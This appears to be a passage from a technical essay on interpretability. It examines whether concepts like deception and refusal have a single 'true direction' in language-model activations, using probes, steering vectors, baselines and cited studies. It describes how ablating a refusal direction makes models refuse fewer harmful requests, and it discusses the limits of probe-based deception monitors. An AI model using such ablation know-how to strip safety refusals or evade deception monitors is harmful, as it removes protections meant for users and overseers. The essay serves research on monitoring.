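A network with random weights has learned nothing about films, but its activations still depend on the words in the review. The same could happen with the instruction pairs, since even random attention weights pass some trace of "honest" or "deceptive" to later tokens. If a probe on a randomised model had an AUROC of 0.95 on these pairs, an AUROC of 0.999 on the trained model would be much less impressive than a comparison with chance alone would suggest.

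Different baselines test different explanations:

- The same architecture with random weights shows how much a probe can recover from the text without any learning.
- Random weights in one block show whether what that block learned matters.
- Shuffled labels show how well the probe can fit noise.
- Partly trained versions of the model show when the information appears during training.
- A random rotation of the activations tests whether a particular direction matters to the layers that follow. It is no use for a refitted linear probe, which would simply rotate with the data.

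Most of these controls take little compute. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

Random baselines complement the other controls but can't replace them, because a trained model that tracks only the instruction would probably also beat a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the remaining problem a mismatch between the estimand and the claim, as when researchers show that they can decode a concept from a network and conclude that the network computes it.

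### Reporting several sets of controls

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them rather than choosing one. Researchers could do the same with controls by building the direction under several different sets of controls and saying what each result would mean.

| Held constant | If the direction still separates deception from honesty | If it no longer does |
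|---|---|---|
| Tone | Tone isn't the explanation | Tone was the whole signal, or the model deceives by means of tone |
| Instruction | It isn't just a trace of the prompt | It tracked the prompt, or there were too few unprompted cases to tell |
| Entropy | It isn't just uncertainty over wording | Entropy was a confound, or the control removed an effect of deception |
| Believed falsity | It also covers misleading by omission | It is a direction for lying in the narrow sense |

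A negative result under a single control can usually mean either that the direction tracked the controlled variable or that the researcher overcontrolled. The other rows may help decide which. For example, if a direction fails when tone is held constant but works on unprompted deception in many settings, including some with no unusual tone, overcontrol is the more plausible explanation.

The claim can hold even if the direction fails some controls. A claim about lying doesn't require the last row, because believed falsity is part of a lie. But the instruction row is essential for a claim that the model represents an intention to mislead. Researchers should decide in advance which rows matter, because otherwise they could dismiss any unwelcome failure as overcontrol.

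## Whether a concept has one true direction

The vector that researchers compute for deception depends on the controls, the dataset and what the vector is for. There may be no single target that all these vectors approximate, so better methods may not lead to one vector that suits every purpose. "The true direction" could also mean at least four different things, some of which researchers could not find.

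### Four meanings of "the true direction"

The true direction could be the vector whose scores best match a human definition of the concept. This requires an agreed definition and a chosen set of texts on which to compare vectors, and even then more than one vector may qualify. If a direction separates every deceptive text from every honest one with some margin, tilting it slightly gives another direction that also separates them. If no direction separates them perfectly, the best one depends on how common each kind of text is. For example, a collection with many lies and few misleading omissions favours a direction that detects lies well.

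The phrase could also mean a variable that the model computes with, which earlier layers write into the activations and later layers read to determine the output. This is a claim about the model that can be false, since a model might have several such variables for deception, or none. The variable also might not match the human definition. For example, a model might compute something like "the user would object to this if they knew", which accompanies most deception but is not the same thing.

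"One true direction" could also mean a vector that succeeds in every use. There may be many such vectors or none, depending on the standards they must meet. In the earlier example, an activation is h = (s + n, n), where s is a signal of deception and n is formality. As t grows from 0 to 1, the direction (1, −t) improves as a probe, from an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.92, but adding it to the activation lowers formality by t/(1 + t) for each unit by which it raises s. If a developer needs an AUROC of at least 0.80 and can accept a formality loss of up to 0.35 per unit of s, any t between about 0.33 and 0.53 will do. If the developer instead needs an AUROC of 0.90, t must be at least 0.77, which lowers formality by at least 0.43 per unit of s, so no vector of this kind meets both requirements.

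Finally, the true direction could be the limit that directions approach as researchers add better controls, but this limit exists only if researchers agree on which variables to remove. In the toy model of lying, the direction is p + f, where p stands for the purpose to mislead and f for believed falsity. Controlling for falsity leaves p, controlling for the purpose leaves f, and controlling for both leaves nothing. A definition of lying could settle which variables to remove, but the limit would then only be the vector that best fits that definition.

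Of these four, only the model's own variable could exist regardless of what people choose to define, measure or control for, so the case for a single target depends mainly on it.

### The case for a single target

Someone who believes in a single target can still agree that developers should choose controls by use. They deny only that the concept itself changes with the use. On this view, monitors and steering vectors are like clinical and oven thermometers, which differ in range and precision and can't do each other's jobs, but measure the same quantity, temperature.

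We also have some reason to expect such a quantity. A model encounters lies in novels, court reports and conversations, and it has a limited number of dimensions for storing intermediate results. Computing deception once and reusing the result would use fewer dimensions than computing it separately for each kind of text. If models do this, we can test the prediction that directions from different datasets share a part that both reveals the concept and changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations.

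### The causal inner product

Even if a concept has one vector for reading and another for steering, a fixed rule might connect them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose such a rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In slides on this work, Park and colleagues list three things people mean when they call a concept linear: the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", are parallel; a linear probe can measure the concept; or adding a vector can change it. They note that it was unclear how these meanings are related or which is right.

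Their account concerns the last step of a language model, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector, which the model stores for each possible next token y. For a text like "He is the", the model's preference between two words is then

log [Pr("queen" | x) / Pr("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

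Suppose the differences between all such male and female words point in one direction, r_gender. Then the inner product of λ(x) with r_gender measures how strongly the model favours the female word, so r_gender is the reading vector for gender. In the same way, the differences between English words and their French translations give a second reading vector, r_language.

Adding a vector u to λ(x) changes the preference for female words by u·r_gender and the preference for French words by u·r_language. A good steering vector for gender therefore has a positive inner product with r_gender and is orthogonal to r_language.

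The causal inner product gives this vector by measuring angles differently. It has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb for some matrix M. Park and colleagues require that ⟨r₁, r₂⟩ = 0 for the reading vectors of any two causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary independently. For gender and language, this means (M r_gender)·r_language = 0, so M r_gender is a steering vector that leaves language unchanged. The same matrix converts every reading vector into its steering vector.

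For example, let r_gender = (1, 0) and r_language = (1, 1). Adding r_gender itself would raise both preferences by 1. The matrix

M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

makes the two reading vectors orthogonal in the new sense, and M r_gender = (1, −1). Adding this vector raises the preference for female words by 1 and leaves the preference for French words unchanged.

The account also explains why ordinary angles between unembedding vectors mean little. Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ(x), for any invertible matrix A, leaves the model's predictions the same but can change the cosines. The existence of linear structure may be less arbitrary than these angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a theorem that, under specific conditions, linear properties of this kind hold in all models that give the same output probabilities or in none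 of them.

All this is encouraging for a single target, but it depends on strong assumptions, and deception violates most of them:

- Pairs of next words must differ only in the concept. Gender has such pairs, but no word is the deceptive counterpart of "Paris".
- The other concepts must be causally separable from it. A constitutive feature isn't, since nobody can vary lying while holding believed falsity fixed.
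- The derivation covers the final activation, which the model converts into probabilities in one step. Most probes and steering vectors use middle layers, with a lot of nonlinear computation still to come.
- Someone has to find M. With 4,096 dimensions it has more than eight million free entries, and the known pairs of separable concepts fix only a few of them. The usual choice is the inverse covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors, which assumes that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary.

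In experiments with LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found linear representations of concepts and a connection between reading and steering them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the directions for gender, translation into French and the capital of a country were orthogonal when the concepts were separable. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post about this work, found such orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not occur. This is expected because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the influence of the main directions that real vectors share. The orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that M captures which concepts are separable.

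Even if all the assumptions hold, the concept has two vectors. They point in the same direction only if M leaves the direction of the reading vector unchanged.

### One refusal direction or several

The best-known evidence for a single direction concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But they studied only refusals on safety grounds.

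Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a mean-difference direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets concerned hate speech, crime or professional advice. Others contained requests that the model is unable to fulfil, that treat it as human, or that leave out necessary information. One contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal.

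Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. The directions differed more in how they made it refuse, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

Ablation separated the directions better. Ablating the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets on missing abilities, human traits and missing information. When Joad and colleagues computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 sets, ablating it suppressed refusal broadly.

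A small model reproduces most of this. Let the direction for the i-th kind of refusal be r + sᵢ, where r is common to all refusals and sᵢ is specific to one kind, and let all these vectors be orthogonal with length 1. Then:

- Any two directions have a cosine of 0.5.
- Adding any of them adds all of r, so the model refuses, in the manner of sᵢ.
- Ablating r + s₁ from an activation r + s₂ leaves half of r, so some refusals of the second kind survive.
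- Ablating the average of all 11 directions from r + s₂ removes r completely.

The nearly orthogonal pairs fit this model less well because they have little in common. Part of r may also come from the study's design, because most of the directions used the same pool of harmless prompts as negatives. Subtracting the same average from different vectors makes the resulting directions more alike.

Still, r could plausibly be a variable that the model itself uses. Joad and colleagues also looked for it with sparse autoencoders and found a substantial set of features active in many kinds of refusal, along with a long tail of features specific to particular styles. But they read the activations just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model will refuse. The shared features could therefore represent the model's decision to refuse, even if it represents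 its reasons for refusing quite separately.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has several independent mechanisms. They used optimisation to search for vectors that increase refusal when added and reduce it when ablated, while changing little on harmless requests. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions had these properties. A cone here is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few orthogonal vectors.

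Many directions could pass an *addition* test even if the model has a single refusal variable, so their success would show little. If adding a small vector v changes refusal by g·v, then every vector with a positive dot product with g increases refusal. Five orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of about 0.45 with g, and each would steer at about 45% of full strength. Ablation is a stricter test. If an activation contains refusal only along g, ablating one of the five vectors would remove just a fifth of that component, which probably wouldn't stop the model refusing. Several orthogonal directions that each pass both tests would therefore count against the simplest single-direction account.

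Wollschläger and colleagues also found that ablating one direction can change how strongly later layers express another, even when the two are orthogonal. So they searched for directions that met a stricter test of independence, in which ablating either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several, though each additional direction had less effect on refusal.

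It is uncertain how many separate mechanisms these directions reveal. The search used the same target replies for every direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues had produced these refusals and compliant answers by steering with the ordinary mean difference. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. On the other hand, an optimiser looks for any vector that works, so it may find some that the model seldom uses on ordinary text.

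### Methods that use one direction for both jobs

The idea that a concept has one true direction would be more plausible if the same vector could both read and steer the concept well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored reading and steering separately for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The table gives average scores over two layers of each model, with steering scored from 0 to 2.

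| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen for its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| First principal component of differences between examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
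| First principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting, with no vector | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Across the eight methods that use vectors, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is only about 0.29. With so few methods, this could easily be chance, so it doesn't support the idea that better detectors are better steering vectors. The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference had more than twice the probe's steering score. The vector trained only for steering did worst at steering, so training a vector for a use doesn't guarantee that it will work well for that use.

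ReFT-r1 provides the strongest evidence in these results that a single vector is best for both detection and steering. Its detection score was statistically indistinguishable from the best, and its steering score was more than double that of the mean difference. But it is trained to find a good compromise between the two jobs, which can exist even if the best vectors for them differ. Its detection was also weaker in the later layer of the larger model, where its AUROC was 0.869 and the probe's was 0.942.

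Authorship is a nuisance variable in the data for every concept, because a different language model wrote the positive texts and the model under study wrote the negative training texts. A direction for any concept could therefore include a component for authorship, and steering with it could change the style of replies. The detection test also includes harder negatives written by the other model, which authorship doesn't help distinguish from the positives. Even so, a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.914, so a high detection score is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

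A different approach derives both uses from the same nonlinear predictor. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use what they call a recursive feature machine, which works like this at each layer:

1. Train a nonlinear predictor to tell from an activation whether the text has the concept.
2. For each training example, compute the gradient of the prediction, which shows how small changes to the activation would alter it.
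3. Average these gradients' outer products into a matrix, which records the directions that matter most for the prediction.
4. Retrain the predictor with a measure of distance that gives those directions more weight, and repeat.
5. Take the leading eigenvectors of the final matrix as concept vectors.

Beaglehole and colleagues steer a model by adding one vector at each layer. For detection, they can use several vectors per layer, and they train a second predictor on the scores from all the layers. Combining layers raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.8% on one benchmark for detecting made-up content, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The steering and detection vectors have a common source, but the best detector uses more than one direction.

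Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steer with these vectors and let the strength depend on the text:

h′ = h + (c·h + b) d

The steering vector d comes from a probe and stays fixed. The *sensing vector* c and the number b determine how much of d to add to each activation. Hsu and colleagues train c and b at every layer to make ten example replies more probable. They tested the method on 11 tasks, such as writing code in C++ or giving a more positive review. These are the average accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

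| Direction d | Monitoring, average over layers | Monitoring, best layer | Steering, fixed strength | Steering, learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 95.1% | 99.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Random | 66.5% | 90.1% | 24.7% | 63.1% |

The same directions did better than random ones at both jobs, as we would expect if they had found something real. Probes also steered better here than in AxBench. At a fixed strength, logistic regression directions averaged 68.0% over four models, compared with 66.6% for mean differences. Hsu and colleagues steered at every layer and on different tasks, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but steering with a probe is evidently not always a disadvantage.

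The monitoring test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the results can't show whether the directions would work for monitoring the concept in other settings. In the coding task, the monitor only had to distinguish requests for C++ from requests for Python.

The steering figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. With a learned strength, random directions were competitive on 6 of the 11 tasks. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, c and b together contain 131,104 learned numbers, which can evidently produce much of the steering effect whatever d is. Vectors learned by two fine-tuning methods could steer well but averaged only 69% and 72% in monitoring on this model, little better than random vectors. A vector that steers well therefore need not be a good monitor, and may not represent the concept at all.

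### What steering experiments can't identify

If two different vectors change a model's behaviour in the same way, its behaviour can't tell us which of them is the true direction. For small pushes, steering with v at strength α changes the model's next-token scores by roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose that later layers ignore some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

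J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers just as v does. The same is true of v + 2v₀, v + 3v₀ and infinitely many others.

This argument is correct but shows less than it seems to, because all these vectors still contain v, and v₀ by itself does nothing. If we treat vectors as equivalent when they differ only by something the later layers ignore, each set of equivalent vectors has a unique shortest member, which a researcher could choose.

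Suppose someone adds to v a perpendicular vector of the same length and finds that the model behaves much as it did with v alone. The sum has a cosine of 0.71 with v, so the experiment shows only that the addition did little. To show that a very different vector has the same effect, the experimenter would have to *replace* v with the perpendicular vector.

Researchers could also overestimate how much the later layers ignore. J differs from prompt to prompt, so the later layers ignore v₀ only if it has no effect on any prompt. Activations can vary little along v₀ in ordinary text without meeting this condition. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example of echo features, the toxicity of the current token never varied in the data, yet the model responded strongly when someone changed it.

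One direction can replace another when the measure of behaviour is coarse. Suppose a push v raises a refusal score by g·v, where g = (1, 1). The perpendicular vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) each raise the score by 2, but they can still differ in every other effect. Joad and colleagues' nearly orthogonal refusal directions are close to a real example, because they produced similar refusal rates but different kinds of reply. Choosing between them would require measuring more than the refusal rate, such as the reasons given.

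The more of a model's behaviour researchers measure, the better that behaviour identifies a direction. A single score, such as a refusal rate or a sentiment rating, leaves thousands of dimensions undetermined. Successfully steering such a score with a vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector is *the* direction for a concept.

### Concepts without a settled definition

Even complete knowledge of a model wouldn't settle which direction is the true one for a concept if people disagree on what the concept is. For example, Joad and colleagues include a model's requests for missing information in a broad class of refusals and non-compliance, but an everyday speaker might call such replies helpful.

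This disagreement can change the vector a lot or very little. In the small model above, dropping two of the 11 kinds, such as those about incomplete or ambiguous requests, hardly changes the average direction. The averages over 11 and nine kinds have a cosine of 0.99 because r dominates both. But the average over all 11 has a cosine of only 0.74 with the direction for a single kind, so someone who means only one kind of refusal would use a noticeably different vector from someone who means all of them.

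The problem is probably worse for deception. Probes trained on different deception datasets transferred poorly to one another, sometimes with an AUROC below chance, so there is no sign yet that their directions share a large component that would make disagreement over the definition harmless. The direction that fits best then depends considerably on whether a misleading omission counts as deception.

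The variables a model uses don't determine what an operator needs to detect. If a model handles lies and misleading omissions with one variable and jokes with another, perhaps the first variable is what "deception" should mean for this model. That would be an interesting discovery about the model, but a bank that must prevent misleading omissions needs a monitor that detects them even if the model processes them separately from lies. Even if a variable is the model's real one for deception, it could cause false alarms if it also responds to bluffing in card games.

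### Pairs, subspaces, classes and indexed directions

Several positions lie between one true vector for every purpose and no truth of the matter at all.

One answer is that a concept has two vectors, one for reading and one for writing. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the assumption that activations contain a vector for each feature from the assumption that a linear probe can recover the feature. Its two-feature example has the same geometry as the deception and formality example. Sparse autoencoders also have two vectors for each feature, and Wu and colleagues used one to detect concepts and the other to steer.

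Using a pair of vectors for one concept, one for probing and one for steering, explains why good probes and good steering vectors differ without assuming two concepts. The choice of controls still matters, because confounded data can distort both vectors. The correct probe also depends on which other features it must not respond to, so adding a feature to that list can change the pair.

A concept could also occupy a subspace or a cone. This suits refusal, since different kinds of refusal seem to share something without being the same. But a subspace that contains r + s₁ and r + s₂ also contains s₁ − s₂, which changes the manner of refusing without adding any refusal. Developers would still have to choose a direction within the subspace for each job. Adding dimensions always improves the fit to the training data, so a subspace needs testing on new data even more than a single vector does.

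Another position is that "the direction" is an equivalence class, the set of all vectors that the available tests can't distinguish. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Steering experiments can't distinguish vectors that differ only in ways that don't affect later layers, and probe scores can't distinguish those that differ only along axes where the activations never vary. These classes may not be the same, so a researcher should say which tests a claimed direction has passed. Readers then know what would refute or refine the claim, but a developer still needs another way to choose a vector from the class.

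Finally, a researcher could define a direction by the question it is used to answer. Instead of "the deception direction", they would refer to the direction for detecting false statements about what an agent has done, in a given model and layer, on a given kind of traffic. This is closest to how directions have behaved in experiments so far. But a researcher could respond to each failure by narrowing the definition until it covers only the dataset on which the direction worked. For the definition to be useful, the researcher has to specify where the direction should keep working, including some conditions that nobody has tested yet.

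These positions can be combined. For example, a steering vector for safety refusals may be the writing half of a pair, lie in a subspace for refusal in general, and be known only up to an equivalence class. Each position is also compatible with the idea that models have variables of their own.

### Reusing a direction for a new purpose

Realism about features is the view that a model's internal variables exist whether or not anyone finds them useful, and that a concept direction is correct if it corresponds to one of them. A strict pragmatist, of the kind Joshi and colleagues criticise, judges a direction only by its success on chosen tasks. Much of the literature doesn't choose between these views. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* finds that a substantial fraction of earlier work mainly assumes the hypothesis to justify using probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors.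 The number of papers that use these tools is therefore a poor guide to how often researchers have tested the realist claim.

Realists and pragmatists expect different results when someone reuses a direction for a new task. Suppose a company has a good monitor for deception and wants to turn it into a steering vector. A realist who thinks the monitor has found the model's own variable would expect this to work once the company converts the reading vector into the corresponding writing vector. If it failed, the realist would suspect that the monitor had been reading a correlate of that variable. A pragmatist would expect success only to the extent that the new task resembles the old one, and would mainly conclude from a failure that the company needs a different vector.

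Realism has done fairly well for refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction from requests with missing information, and it also made the model refuse harmful requests, which it wasn't built to do. A purely task-based view gives less reason to expect that. Realists can explain it by a refusal variable shared by both tasks, although a pragmatist could reply that both tasks end in the same sort of output.

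Deception seems different, because probes for it transfer poorly between datasets, as one would expect if each probe had learned the correlates of one task. A realist can answer that the model has a deception variable that nobody has found yet. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust an existing probe in a new setting.

The difference between refusal and deception makes some sense. A model has to decide whether to refuse in almost every conversation, and the first words of its reply show the result. It may have no similar need to decide whether it is deceiving someone, since it could produce a lie, an evasion and a villain's dialogue in quite different ways. Realism could therefore be true for refusal but not for deception.

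In a fair test, each side would make its predictions before measuring. Researchers could build a set of probes, convert each into a steering vector by a fixed rule, and predict how strongly each should steer if it had found the model's own variable. They would then measure the steering and check whether these predictions were more accurate than ones based only on the similarity of the tasks. The test should include concepts for which reusing a direction seems likely to fail, because refusal and sentiment alone would favour the realist.

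Developers have to test a reused direction before relying on it, whether or not they think the concept has one true direction. If they have labelled examples of the new task, computing a new mean difference is usually easier than arguing about the old one. The question matters more when there are no such examples, as with a monitor for a kind of misbehaviour that no one has yet observed, because the developer has to trust the direction without testing it on the new task.
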